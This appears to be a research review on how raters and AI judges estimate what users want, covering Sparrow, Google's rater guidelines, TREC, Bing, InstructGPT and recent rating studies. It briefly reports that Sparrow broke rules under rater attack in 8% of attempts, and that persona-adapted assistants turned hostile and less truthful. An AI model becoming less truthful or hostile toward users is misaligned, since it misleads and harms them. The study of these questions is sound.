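DeepMind relied more on written rules. It split the goals of helpful, correct and harmless conversation into 23 rules for Sparrow, each short enough to understand on its own. One prohibited financial advice but allowed general questions about investment. In one task, a rater saw a single rule, tried to get the model to break it, and recorded whether it had. In another, raters picked the best of several replies. DeepMind trained separate reward models on the two kinds of judgement and used both to improve Sparrow.

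Raters have to guess much less about the user when they check an answer against a rule. They can judge whether an answer gives medical advice without knowing whether a nurse or a patient will read it. But if both answers about the blood test follow every rule, raters can't use the rules to tell which is better, and DeepMind still needed raters to pick the best reply.

That second task often had no real user. A model wrote candidate lines for both the user and the assistant, and raters picked the best of each to continue the conversation, so they were choosing replies for a plausible invented person. When raters tried to break a rule, they played the user themselves, but few real users would share that aim.

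Raters judged that Sparrow broke the rule in 8% of these attempts. They sometimes disagreed about violations even after careful consideration, and Glaese and colleagues accept that some of the rules were ambiguous.

Rules also shift the work of understanding users from raters to the people who write the rules. DeepMind's researchers based their rules on published work on the harms of language models, and consulted an in-house legal expert about the rules on legal, financial and medical advice. A company lawyer is a good judge of what the company can safely let a chatbot tell people, but that may not be what a patient needs to hear.

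### What Google teaches its search raters

Google's search raters do similar work on a far larger scale. In its overview *Search Quality Rater Guidelines*, Google says it has about 16,000 raters and describes them as representing "real users and their likely information needs". Rijo (2026) gives the same number in *Explaining Search Quality Rater Guidelines* and adds that the raters' scores help to test and train the rankings. The raters often compare results from the current search engine with results from a version that Google is testing, which is close to choosing between two answers.

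Google's *Search Quality Rater Guidelines* of May 2019 had a section headed "Raters Must Represent the User". By December, the heading in Google's *General Guidelines* (2019) was "Raters Must Represent People in their Rating Locale", where "locale" means the language and place whose results they judge. The September 2025 edition, *General Guidelines* (2025), keeps this wording. The newer heading describes a more realistic task, because a rater in Manila can know what people there usually mean by a phrase without knowing what one of them had in mind.

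In the 2025 edition of its rater guidelines, Google tells raters not to base ratings on their own opinions, preferences, religious beliefs or political views, and reminds them that users' needs may differ from theirs. It also asks them to draw on their experience as ordinary web users, and requires them to turn off their ad blockers so that they see pages as other visitors would. This is a sensible aim, but raters may find it hard to separate their experience from their tastes, for example when they find a page irritating and have to decide whether most people would too.

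The manual runs to more than 180 pages, and much of it teaches raters what searchers may want. It has sections on queries with several meanings, meanings that change over time and the user's location. It distinguishes between people who want to know something, do something, reach a particular website or visit a place in person. Raters then score how well a result meets the need, on a scale from "Fully Meets" to "Fails to Meet", and Google gives examples of queries for which no result can earn the top score.

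"Explain my blood test results" seems to belong with those queries. A search engine can show a varied page of results, as Google recommends for searches with many possible meanings, and let the nurse and the patient each pick a link. A chatbot usually gives one answer, so a wrong guess about the user matters more. The distinction is becoming less sharp, since Google has added examples of AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results, to the manual, as Search Engine Land reports in *Google updates search quality raters guidelines adding AI Overview examples*.

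### Grounds for claiming to know what a user needs

Raters often rely on shared experience to judge what a stranger needs. Most adults have written an awkward email or lost interest in a job, so a rater's own reaction is probably a fair guide for requests like these. Many have also had a blood test, but a rater reads someone else's results calmly, as part of a paid job, so her reaction may be a less reliable guide to what that person needs.

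She can also make inferences from the text. Sometimes this is enough, as when the asker mentions an exam on Friday. In other cases the wording is evidence, but the rater doesn't know how strong it is. Suppose 60% of people who paste in blood results are patients and the rest are nurses or students, and that a tenth of the patients and half of the others write in medical shorthand. A request in shorthand then comes from a patient only about 23% of the time (0.06 out of 0.26), and B becomes the better bet. The rater can notice the shorthand, but she can't know these percentages.

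A doctor can confirm that B is accurate, which matters a great deal for medical questions. But her expertise doesn't ensure that she can tell whether the asker will understand B, and after years of using medical vocabulary she may overestimate how many people understand it.

The developer can find out who sends such requests more easily than any rater can, because it can survey its users or study its logs. It can then pass on what it learns through guidelines. This seems the most promising of the four grounds, because it gives raters numbers they lack. But if a guideline is wrong, every rater who follows it makes the same mistake, and their agreement hides the error. Google has a separate check on its raters' work, because it also runs live experiments and looks at what people click on and whether they abandon a search.

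More information about a user does not always lead to a better answer. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. For each question, a model wrote one answer with access to personal details about the participant and one without. When the researchers told the model to use the details where relevant, participants preferred the personalised answer 39% of the time, preferred the other 42% of the time, and otherwise rated the two about equal. When the researchers told it to use the details wherever possible, participants preferred the personalised answer 35% of the time and the other 49%.

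Raters could make the same mistake. A rater who learned that the asker was a nurse would probably choose B. But the nurse may be the frightened one tonight, and want to hear that this is common and treatable.

### Whether there is a preference to record

The user may not have a definite preference for the rater to find. Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that people always have one, even when they are judging for themselves. They point out that social scientists have studied how to measure preferences for sixty years, and argue that developers should ask whether a response reflects a preference at all before they ask how to combine it with others. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave almost unrelated answers when researchers asked them the same political question at different times, because they were answering without a settled opinion.

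Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish four kinds of response. A rater may have no view and click only because the task requires it. She may form a view on the spot from whatever she happens to notice. She may misread the item or the question. Or she may have a real preference, which should stay the same if the wording changes or she is asked again a few days later.

These checks will miss an important problem when one rater always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another always takes it to mean comforting. Each rater will be consistent, but they will disagree about the blood test every time.

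The paper's evidence comes from two existing datasets of human ratings. In one of them, PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which someone rated the same answer to the same prompt more than once and gave scores at least 15 points apart. One person rated the same chatbot reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers attributed 25 of the 44 cases to raters having no view and 14 to raters making up a view on the spot. These counts don't show how common such responses are, because the researchers chose the cases for being inconsistent. They also used the content of the prompt to tell the two kinds apart, so the finding that inconsistent ratings of greetings reflect no real view is partly true by definition.

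In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various requests were, from 0 to 100. Three pairs of requests had the same meaning in different words. A rater's two scores for a pair were within 15 points 71% of the time, but more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and 0 to a reworded version.

The finding that removing inconsistent raters reverses 18.6% of majority verdicts on harm comes from PluriHarms alone. Its raters scored requests rather than choosing between two answers, so the finding may not carry over to ordinary preference data. The direction of the change is still worrying because the more consistent half of the raters scored requests about 13 points more harmful on average than the other half, which means the inconsistency did not simply cancel out.

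Two other things could explain part of the result. Removing raters will flip some close verdicts even if the developer picks them at random. And a rater who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so some of the link between consistency and severity may come from the scale. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering raters this way would produce a better reward model. They do address whether raters were simply not paying attention, and report that the inconsistencies persisted among those who passed attention checks.

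They also accept that comparing two concrete answers is sometimes more direct than reporting an abstract preference, and that many such comparisons probably do reflect stable preferences. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports a small test of that stability. Participants chose which of two answers to their own questions they would prefer to receive, so they had all the knowledge a rater lacks. Three days later, ten of them judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0%). The rate was 73.9% when they had first called an answer "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better".

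With so few comparisons, the true overall rate could easily be anywhere from 57% to 79%, and the gap between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance. Participants could also answer "about the same" the second time, so not every mismatch was a reversal. Still, these people were judging answers to their own questions, and the researchers had chosen pairs that differed substantially.

If the 68% figure is roughly right, even a rater who knew the user's preferences perfectly would disagree with her about one time in five, and possibly one in three. Suppose that, for every pair, the user leans towards one answer and picks it 80% of the time. Leaving ties aside, she would repeat her own choice in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of cases, and the rater would match her choice on a given day 80% of the time. If she were instead certain about some pairs and indifferent about the rest, a 68% repeat rate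 would mean that the rater also matched her only 68% of the time.

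## How often raters and AI judges get users' preferences right

Users do not always repeat their own choices, so no rater can match them every time. Researchers need two judgements of the same item to measure how close raters come. A first-party label comes from the person whose need prompted the request, and a third-party label comes from someone judging on that person's behalf. Search engine researchers were comparing the two kinds of label long before chatbots were widely used, and some of their tests are very large.

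### Gold, silver and bronze assessors

In search research, an "assessor" is a rater who decides whether a document is relevant to a query. Many early assessors worked for the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), a long-running programme in which research groups test search systems on shared document collections. In the 2008 paper *Relevance assessment*, Bailey and colleagues sorted assessors into three grades. Gold assessors had come up with the topic themselves. Silver assessors had not, but they were experts in the subject. Bronze assessors were neither the topic's creators nor experts.

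Chouldechova and Mease (2013) report in *Differences in Search Engine Evaluations Between Query Owners and Non-Owners* that gold assessors in that study agreed more closely with silver assessors than with bronze ones. Knowing the subject therefore seems to partly make up for not knowing what only the author knows. They also describe work by Kinney and colleagues on programming and biomedical queries, in which raters without specialist knowledge paid too much attention to whether a page prominently repeated the query's words. A rater who knew no medicine might make the same mistake with the blood test and reward an answer for mentioning ferritin and haemoglobin often.

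Ellen Voorhees, however, concluded that it made little difference to the ranking of search systems whether labels came from the people who had written the TREC topics or from other people. *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences* (Thomas, Spielman and colleagues, 2024) cites her figure of 0.94 on Kendall's tau for how well the rankings of 33 sets of search results matched when different assessors supplied the labels. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A tau of 0.94 means that about 97% of pairs kept their order and about 16 of the 528 pairs changed places.

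Individual labels can differ a good deal without changing how search systems rank against each other. If an assessor wrongly rejects a document, every system that found it scores lower, and their order may not change. The same effect may help a developer who only wants to know which of two finished models is better on average. Training on the labels is riskier, because a reward model can learn any mistake that raters make regularly.

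TREC assessors also had help that raters of chatbots usually lack. A topic comes with a description of what the query means and a longer note on which documents should count, so an assessor who didn't write the query has little left to guess. For example, according to the note for "hubble telescope achievements", whoever wrote the query wants scientific achievements, so a page solely about the telescope's faults and repairs is not relevant.

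### Raters judging their own searches

Chouldechova (Stanford University) and Mease (Google) tested whether the person who typed a query judges the results better than a stranger does. They could not track down the people behind the queries in Google's logs, so they asked raters for their own queries. On seven occasions over 19 weeks, they invited a large pool of paid American raters to each submit one query from their Google history that they had made for personal reasons. The raters submitted 23,530 queries in total.

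In each of six experiments, a rater saw a query with two sets of ten results side by side, in random order, and either picked the side she would prefer if she were the user or stated no preference. The researchers assigned each query to its owner and to five other raters from the same pool. They did not tell raters which queries were their own, so an owner could recognise hers only from memory. Because the same people were owners of some queries and strangers to others, differences in training or pay cannot explain the results.

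In five of the experiments, the researchers deliberately made one set of results worse than the other, either by reordering Google's results or by fetching results for a damaged query. They assumed that Google's own ranking is better, on average, than any reshuffled version.

| Experiment | Better set | Worse set | Ratings needed from owners | Ratings needed from others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Google's 1st result, then its 12th to 20th | Its 1st result, then its 42nd to 50th | 19 | 24 |
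| 2 | Google's top ten | The same, with two results from places 2–5 and two from places 6–10 swapped | 191 | 322 |
| 3 | Google's top ten | The 11th and 12th results inserted in second and third place | 60 | 60 |
| 4 | Google's 1st result, then its 12th to 20th | The 21st result inserted in fifth place | 1,381 | 1,545 |
| 5 | Google's top ten | The top ten for the same query without its third word | 24 | 43 |

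The last two columns give the smallest number of ratings needed to show, with conventional statistical confidence, that the better set really was better. Using owners reduced that number by 44% in experiment 5 and 41% in experiment 2, but did not reduce it in experiment 3.

Chouldechova and Mease scored a rating +1 if it favoured the better set, −1 if it favoured the worse one, and 0 if the rater had no preference. Owners had the higher average in all five experiments, by between 0.003 and 0.049, though the differences in experiments 3 and 4 were small enough to be due to chance. Even the largest gap is equivalent to only about five in every hundred ratings changing from no preference to favouring the better set.

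Such a small gap can save many ratings because the number needed depends on the square of the average score:

n > (C / average score)²

where n is the number of ratings and C depends on how much the ratings vary and how much confidence the researcher wants. Suppose owners average 0.14 and strangers 0.10, with equal variation. Owners then need only 51% as many ratings, since (0.10 / 0.14)² = 0.51. If the averages are 0.34 and 0.30, the same gap of 0.04 reduces the number only to 78%. First-party labels are therefore most valuable when two options are close in quality, provided that owners can still tell them apart. In experiment 4 the sets differed so slightly that owners had little advantage.

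Experiment 5 used queries of at least five words, such as "Chase Freedom Mastercard double warranty", from which the researchers removed "Mastercard" to produce the worse results. Owners chose the worse set less often than strangers did, whereas in experiment 1 the main difference was that owners stated "no preference" less often. A stranger who can't decide adds little information, but one who confidently picks the worse set gives the search engine wrong information. Experiment 5 suggests that strangers make this mistake more often when a query contains details whose importance they don't understand.

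One weakness is that owners had already run these queries on Google. In experiments 2, 3 and 5 the better set was Google's real top ten, so some owners may have preferred it because it looked familiar. Chouldechova and Mease designed experiment 1 to avoid this by making both sets differ from the original in every place but the first, and they still found a significant gap. Experiment 4 had the same protection, but its gap was not significant. The evidence that owners understood their queries better, and were not just remembering the results, therefore comes mainly from experiment 1.

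Other features of the design probably made the gap look smaller than it is. The researchers asked raters not to submit highly personal or confidential queries, which strangers are likely to understand least. The submitted queries also contained about half as many spelling errors as a random sample from Google's logs. Some owners judged their queries weeks after they had needed the answer, and may have forgotten what they were looking for.

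### A search change that only strangers disliked

In experiment 6, Chouldechova and Mease used a real change that Google was considering for its search algorithm, so nobody knew in advance which version was better. In earlier tests, human raters had been fairly negative about the change, while measurements of live traffic were much closer to neutral. In the experiment, people rating results for other people's queries also disliked the change, while people rating results for their own queries were roughly neutral, in line with the live traffic. The difference between the two sets of ratings was statistically significant.

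This is the result that matters most for preference data, because Google could compare both groups with what its users did, and owners came closer. A developer relying on third-party raters might have rejected a change that its users didn't object to.

This experiment is only one case, and it attracted attention because Google's evaluation methods disagreed when they normally agreed. The researchers also withheld the traffic data and the details of the change, and they concede that this prevents them from making a convincing argument. The experiment shows that ordinary raters can seriously misjudge what users think of a change, but not how often they do.

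Chouldechova and Mease expected ratings from the people who made the searches to become more important as search engines tailored results to each person's location and history. They thought strangers' ratings might become completely useless for some tests of personalised results. Chatbots that remember earlier conversations pose the same problem, since a rater may not know why an answer mentions the user's allergy or children.

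### Bing's searchers as the standard

Microsoft went further with its search engine, Bing, and used searchers' own labels to grade third-party labellers. Thomas and colleagues describe how employees and contractors labelled results from their normal searches, and members of the public also gave feedback. They marked results as good, neutral or bad at or near the time of the search, with the whole results page in view. From these labels Microsoft built about 2.5 million pairs of results in which the searcher preferred one to the other, covering about ten languages and fifty countries. A third-party labeller got a pair right by scoring the searcher's preferred result higher.

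| Labeller | Accuracy compared with typical crowd workers | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| Typical crowd workers, with minimal training | Baseline | 1 |
| Best crowd workers, trained and closely supervised | 19% higher | 5 |
| Microsoft employees, mainly specialists in measuring search quality | 24% higher | 8 |
| GPT-4, given instructions chosen by testing | 28% higher | 1/20 |

Thomas and colleagues do not give typical crowd workers' accuracy, but the table shows how high it could have been. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so if GPT-4's was 28% higher in relative terms, typical crowd workers were right at most 78% of the time (100 / 1.28). If it was 28 percentage points higher, the limit is 72%. Either way, they were wrong about at least one pair in five.

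The ordering of the human groups is plausible, since the people who knew most about searchers did best. GPT-4's lead over employees is harder to interpret. GPT-4 is several generations old, so a current model might do better still, but Microsoft had chosen GPT-4's instructions by checking which ones best matched searchers' labels. The collection also included descriptions of what searchers had needed, and Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that the labels would be less accurate for ordinary queries, which have no such description. They add that the figures depend on Microsoft's contracts and training, so another company's raters might compare differently.

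In a separate experiment on 3,000 TREC documents, Thomas and colleagues found that GPT-4's agreement with the people who had written the topics depended heavily on the instructions it was given. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa ranged from 0.20 to 0.64 across 32 versions of the instructions, and from about 0.50 to 0.72 across 42 rewordings of the best version. It was not at all apparent from the wording which versions would do well. In earlier work on documents from the same collection, crowd workers had scored between 0.24 and 0.52.

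Without first-party labels, a developer could easily have picked one of the poor versions and never found out. Choosing by measured agreement with those labels was fairly safe, however. In each of 1,000 random splits of the documents into halves, the best of the 32 versions on one half also beat the plainest version on the other half. An AI judge can thus extend a small number of users' labels to many items, but somebody still has to collect those labels.

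The results seem to have been useful in practice. Thomas and colleagues report that Microsoft gained about six months' worth of improvement in a single step when it retrained parts of its ranking system on GPT-4's labels. But they also describe labelling web pages as in some ways an easy case, because the model had learned from web text and the topics required no personal or private information. These conditions hold less well when somebody asks a chatbot about her blood test or her career.

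### Why more raters do not cure a shared misunderstanding

Some people type a website's name into a search engine just to get to that site. Thomas and colleagues point out that raters who do not recognise such a query will not rate the site itself highly, and that collecting more labels from the same raters will not correct this.

The arithmetic behind Condorcet's jury theorem shows that extra labels can even make matters worse for some users. If n raters judge independently, n is odd, and each is right with probability p, then

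P(majority right) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where the sum runs over every k from (n + 1)/2 to n, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k raters from n. Suppose raters understand most requests well enough to be right 70% of the time, but tend to misread certain others and are right about those only 40% of the time. The final column of the table assumes that they understand four requests in five.

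| Raters per request | Majority right, understood requests | Majority right, misread requests | Majority right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% | 64% |
| 5 | 84% | 32% | 73% |
| 25 | 98% | 15% | 82% |

Overall accuracy rises from 64% to 82%, so the developer has good reason to think that the extra raters were worth paying for. But people whose requests raters tend to misread are now worse off. With one rater they got the right label 40% of the time, and with 25 they get it 15% of the time. However many raters the developer adds, overall accuracy will settle at 80%, because the majority will be right about nearly all of the understood requests and wrong about nearly all of the others. (It can briefly exceed 80%, as it does with 25 raters, while the majority is still occasionally right about a misread request.)

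Raters can also agree with each other and still misjudge what the user wants. Suppose the nurse sent the blood test request, and nine raters in ten assume from the word "my" that the user is a worried patient, so they choose the simpler answer. Two raters will then agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), which is higher than the 73% that OpenAI measured among InstructGPT's raters. The majority of a panel of 25 will almost always choose the answer the nurse didn't want.

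An AI judge has the same weakness, since it may misread a request the same way every time the developer asks. In the TREC experiment, Thomas and colleagues had GPT-4 imitate five raters at once and averaged their scores, which lowered kappa by 0.13 on average. They note that the five simulated raters were not really independent, because the model wrote their scores one after another in a single response.

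Extra raters can help if they know something the first ones did not. Adding nurses to the panel might add the correct interpretation of the request to the data, though if there were only a few, the other raters would still outvote them.

### Predicting what a chat user preferred

*AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) tested third-party judgement using chats between real people and language models. Eleven American adults held 200 conversations about assigned topics such as money, politics or hobbies. Afterwards they went back through each conversation turn by turn and compared three possible replies: the model's original, one the model wrote after learning what they would have preferred, and one they had drafted themselves.

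In a pilot, three other people read the full transcripts of seven of the conversations and saw the three replies without being told which was the original. For each pair of replies, they predicted which one the participant had preferred. Their accuracies were 50.0%, 63.1% and 72.2%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Each conversation had at least five turns, and each turn offered three pairs, so each person made roughly a hundred predictions. But these came from only seven conversations, and several concerned the same participant's taste on the same afternoon, so another seven conversations could easily give different figures. In the three-way comparison, participants may also have favoured the reply they had written. If so, predicting well partly required recognising which reply a person had drafted.

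The three predictors agreed with one another on only 57.6% of pairs. They did better on yes-or-no questions about how the participant had wanted the model to behave, answering 74% to 81% correctly. Perhaps it is easier to tell what kind of behaviour someone wants than which of several replies will satisfy them, but scores would also be high if nearly all participants answered a question the same way.

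Even with an entire conversation to go on, the predictors did very badly when asked what the participant had been looking for, such as advice, a chance to vent or company. Lubrano and colleagues scored this by dividing the number of goals that appeared on both the predictor's and the participant's lists by the number that appeared on either. The averages were between 0.07 and 0.19. Participants could name several goals, and Lubrano and colleagues suggest that the predictors may have selected too few.

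One predictor happened to have been the participant in one of the seven conversations. Weeks later, he matched his own earlier preferences on 60.0% of pairs. The result is weak evidence because it comes from one person and one conversation, but it is consistent with the 68% repeat rate from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. Some of the predictors' errors may come from participants changing their minds.

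Lubrano and colleagues also asked eleven language models to predict the choices in all 200 conversations. The models' accuracy ranged from 45.0% to 64.6%, with Claude Opus 4.7 highest. Five models ranked the three replies in orders that were, on average, slightly negatively correlated with the participants' own rankings. On the seven pilot conversations, the models averaged 54.2%, below two of the three human predictors. Taking the most accurate model for each conversation, which favours the models because it selects them after seeing the results, raises their average to 66.5%. The best human predictor still did better, at 72.2%, but was the only one who did.

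Giving the models more information about the participant did not reliably help. On a subset of 25 conversations, most models' overall benchmark scores did not improve when the researchers added the participant's mood before the conversation and a psychological profile.

The pilot also shows how small samples can mislead. With two predictors, people seemed to predict much better for participants of their own gender, with a correlation of 0.78. When a third predictor joined, the correlation fell to 0.40, which chance could explain. Lubrano and colleagues report both figures to discourage readers from relying on the first.

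### Agreement between stand-ins

*From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026), a study of programmers' requests, shows how fragile agreement can be when nobody has access to the user. It examines "vibe-testing", in which people try a model on their own tasks and judge it by how well it suits them. Among the 51 mostly technical volunteers who answered its survey, 86% had come across a model that felt significantly different from what its test scores suggested.

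Itzhak and colleagues tried to automate the practice. They wrote descriptions of four imaginary users, had a language model rewrite standard programming tasks to suit each one, and had other models judge the answers on that user's behalf. For an imaginary beginner, the judges preferred GPT-5.1 to a smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, on 3% of the original tasks but on 77% of the rewritten ones. If real beginners would react the same way, those who chose a model based only on the original tasks would choose the wrong one.

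To check the AI judges, six graduate students compared answers on behalf of either the beginner or an advanced developer. Two students who judged the same pair of answers chose the same winner 94.4% of the time when the task was in its original form, but only 40.0% of the time when it had been personalised. The students' agreement with the AI judges also fell, from 89.5% to 50.0%.

This striking fall rests on a tiny sample. Only 8 of the 32 items were personalised, and the 40.0% comes from 24 comparisons, each between two students' judgments. All six students judged a couple of shared items, and the counts imply that one of these was personalised. Six people form 15 pairs, so that item probably supplied 15 of the 24 comparisons. If the students had split three against three on it, 6 of those 15 pairs would have agreed, which is also 40%. Itzhak and colleagues call the personalised results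 noisy and inconclusive.

The students' comments are more informative than the percentages. The students called the work exhausting and admitted to skimming the longest answers and relying on rules of thumb. They also found it hard to tell whether an answer satisfied technical preferences that they didn't share or fully understand. Paid raters who judge long answers on behalf of strangers probably face the same difficulties, and personalised prompts tend to produce longer answers.

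Even the 94.4% does not measure accuracy, because the users were imaginary and no first-party labels existed. The students could all have been wrong about what beginners like. The AI judges agreed with one another on every personalised item, but the researchers had selected items on which the judges already tended to agree. Itzhak and colleagues accept that the judges may share a bias and that the difficulty of the students' task is not enough to rule this out.

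### Simulated users

A developer can also replace the user with a language model told to play one. This is cheap, and the developer can always ask the model what its character wanted. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue*, Shoaeinaeini, Harrison and Siddique (2026) generated 9,000 conversations in which one model, playing a customer with an assigned personality, tried to book a hotel or a restaurant through another. They gave the booking assistant no information about personality in some conversations, told it to adapt to any signs of personality it detected in others, and gave it the customer's personality in the rest.

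Two other AI models then judged which assistant the customer would have found more satisfying. They favoured the assistant that adapted to what it detected over the one that did not adapt by 60% to 35%, with the rest ties, and the one that had information about the customer's personality by 57% to 39%. But when that information showed the customer was disagreeable, two of the three models tested answered hostility with hostility, and their assistants lost to the unadapted ones by 68% to 32%. Both kinds of adaptation also made the assistants less truthful. The paper acknowledges that no real user with the relevant personality rated any of the conversations, so the percentages reflect what the AI judges presumed would satisfy the customer.

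Shoaeinaeini and colleagues asked people to check the AI judges on 175 pairs of conversations. With ties allowed as an answer, people agreed with the judges 59.0% of the time and with one another 47.4% of the time. The researchers treat this as support for the judges, and it does suggest that the judges were not choosing arbitrarily.

Agreement between raters, or between a rater and an AI judge, is weak evidence that they were right about the customer. Suppose raters share a common view of what a customer with a particular personality would like, each rater gives this view 70% of the time, and ties are not allowed. Two raters who judge independently will agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). A judge that always gives the common view will agree with each of them 70% of the time. It would therefore look more reliable than the raters even if real customers with that personality wanted the opposite.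 To find out what those customers want, the researchers would need to ask some of them.

The simulated customers were also less varied than their instructions called for. The judges looked for the three most visible traits in each customer and scored the assigned one from 0 to 5. Extraverted and anxious customers scored 4.9, but introverted ones scored about 1.0 and those with a closed, unadventurous personality scored 0.1. Both low-scoring types wrote only about seven or eight words per turn, and Shoaeinaeini and colleagues suggest that the judges mistook them for the model's ordinary manner, which usually came across as calm and stable. Real people also write short messages for many reasons, and a developer who relied on simulated users would have particular trouble learning what those people wanted.

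## How raters are recruited, screened and trained

Before raters compare their first pair of answers, the developer chooses a supplier, sets conditions on who may apply, and tests and trains the applicants. It may later drop more raters or discard some of their labels. Some of these steps can make the pool more like the users or more like the designers, while others do neither. For example, a developer whose panel keeps misreading nurses' requests can add nurses, but only if some apply and it accepts them. The fullest public accounts date from 2022, so they describe past practice.

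### Who gets as far as applying

OpenAI recruited InstructGPT's raters through Upwork and Scale AI. Anthropic used Upwork and Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a website where people do small online tasks for pay, according to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). People who never look for work in such places are excluded before any screening begins. A surgeon or a retired farmer might use a chatbot every day but never think of rating its answers for pay. Recruiting this way makes the raters less like the users without making them more like the designers. It may also partly explain why none of the InstructGPT raters who answered OpenAI's survey was 65 or older.

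The way a platform pays also affects the work. Anthropic found it easier to encourage very high-quality conversations on Upwork, where it could pay by the hour. MTurk workers produced data much faster and supplied about 80% of it. Workers paid per task earn less per hour when a model is slow, and Anthropic raised their pay after some of them reported that one type of model took longer to answer. Without the raise, they would have had a reason to rush their judgements of that type of model.

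Developers then set conditions on language and country. Anthropic invited only MTurk workers who lived in the United States and held the site's "master" qualification, which Amazon gives to workers with a good record. It had also tried the site's general and international workers and found their data considerably worse, though it relied on spot checks, not a systematic study. Its spot checks of workers looked at their writing, but someone who writes awkward English may still be a good judge of which answer is more useful, especially for users who write the same way. Restricting raters to one country makes them more like the users only if most users live there.

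### InstructGPT's entry test

Ouyang and colleagues chose their raters from a larger group of candidates by four criteria:

1. **Flagging sensitive speech.** The researchers labelled prompts and answers that could provoke strong negative feelings, such as toxic, sexual or political text, and measured how often each candidate agreed with them.
2. **Ranking answers.** Candidates ranked several answers to real prompts by overall quality, and the researchers compared these rankings with their own.
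3. **Writing sensitive answers.** Candidates answered a few prompts that needed tact. The researchers marked each answer from 1 to 7 and averaged the marks.
4. **Knowledge of different groups.** Candidates said for which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech.

OpenAI looked for at least 75% agreement on flagging and on ranking, and an average mark of 6 out of 7 for the written answers. These cut-offs were soft, and the researchers made the final choice subjectively because another criterion had no score.

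For three of the four criteria, the standard was the researchers' own labels or marks, so the screening mostly removed people who judged or wrote differently from them. Only the question about cultural groups could have brought in knowledge that the researchers lacked. OpenAI wanted a team that could together recognise sensitive speech about many kinds of people, but it reports that it could not hire contractors on demographic criteria for legal reasons, so it asked about their knowledge instead. The answers may partly reflect confidence, since an outsider might claim to know what offends a group while a member who has heard the group argue about it might hesitate.

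The researchers selected raters using anonymised data, which protected candidates from prejudice but would also have made it hard to notice if the test was rejecting nearly everyone from one country. OpenAI's later survey of raters' backgrounds was also anonymous, so the company could not link a rater's nationality or age to their labels.

### What a 75% cut-off does to a minority view

Suppose that 1,000 people apply. Of these, 300 hold a view that leads them to agree with the designers on only 65% of items, and the other 700 agree on 85%. Each candidate judges 100 items drawn at random from a large stock, and passes with 75 or more matches. If p is a candidate's rate of agreement, then

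P(pass) = Σ C(100, k) pᵏ (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ

where the sum runs over every k from 75 to 100.

| Agreement with the designers | Candidates | Chance of passing | Expected to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 700 | 99.7% | 698 |
| 65% | 300 | 2.1% | 6 |

The test reduces the minority from 30% of the candidates to 0.9% of those who pass. If the developer hires 40 of those who pass at random, there is about a 70% chance that none of them holds the minority view. This can happen even if the test's designers did not intend it or know that the view exists.

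On a test with only 20 items and a pass mark of 15, about a quarter of the minority would pass by luck, and they would make up 10% of the pool. A longer test measures agreement more reliably, so it excludes more of the people who disagree.

These figures are invented. Ouyang and colleagues do not report how many people applied or what they scored, and a soft cut-off would remove fewer people than a strict one. The calculation shows only that a threshold that sounds moderate can exclude almost all of a large minority.

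### Telling a different view from careless work

A developer can fairly reply that the same test removes careless raters. A rater who clicks at random makes the labels worse for everyone, including users who share the minority view. But a careless rater and a careful one with a different view can get the same score.

Suppose one rater holds a minority view that reverses their judgement on two items in seven and doesn't affect the rest. Another rater has no unusual views but is careless and guesses on four items in seven. Both agree with the designers 65% of the time. The table assumes that each item has two possible answers and that raters make their mistakes independently.

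| Rater | Agreement with designers where the view matters | Agreement with designers elsewhere | Overall | Agreement with another rater of the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, shares the designers' view | 85% | 85% | 85% | 74.5% |
| Careful, holds the minority view | 15% | 85% | 65% | 74.5% |
| Careless | 65% | 65% | 65% | 54.5% |

A developer can use existing entry-test results to check whether a candidate's disagreements cluster on certain subjects, and whether the rejected candidates agree with one another. The test can also include items that a careful person will get right whatever their opinions, such as a choice between a sensible reply and gibberish.

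None of these checks is perfect. Raters who save time by always choosing the longer answer will agree with one another, and their disagreements with the designers will cluster on pairs where the designers prefer the shorter answer. Asking candidates to explain a few of their choices would help expose this shortcut. Some people are also inconsistent because they have no settled preference rather than because they are careless.

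A developer can reasonably drop both careless raters and careful raters who disagree with the designers if the raters are there to extend the designers' own judgement. But it should keep the careful raters who disagree if it wants evidence about what users prefer.

InstructGPT provides weak evidence that screening did not mainly remove careless people. OpenAI also hired raters from the same suppliers without giving them the screening test, and used them only for evaluation. These raters agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened raters. If screening had mainly removed careless people, the unscreened raters should have agreed less often. The evidence is weak because the two groups may have judged different items, and the suppliers may already have removed their worst workers.

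OpenAI also divided its screened raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of choices by raters in the training groups and 69.6% of choices by raters in the group left out, so the raters who passed screening were fairly interchangeable. But they had all passed the same test, and the experiment did not measure what the rejected candidates would have preferred.

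### Anthropic's raters chose their own meanings

For its 2022 data, Anthropic let raters decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant and did not filter them by agreement. Coyne therefore places this work in the category of evidence. Anthropic hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would give about as good a return as a smaller, more heavily checked dataset.

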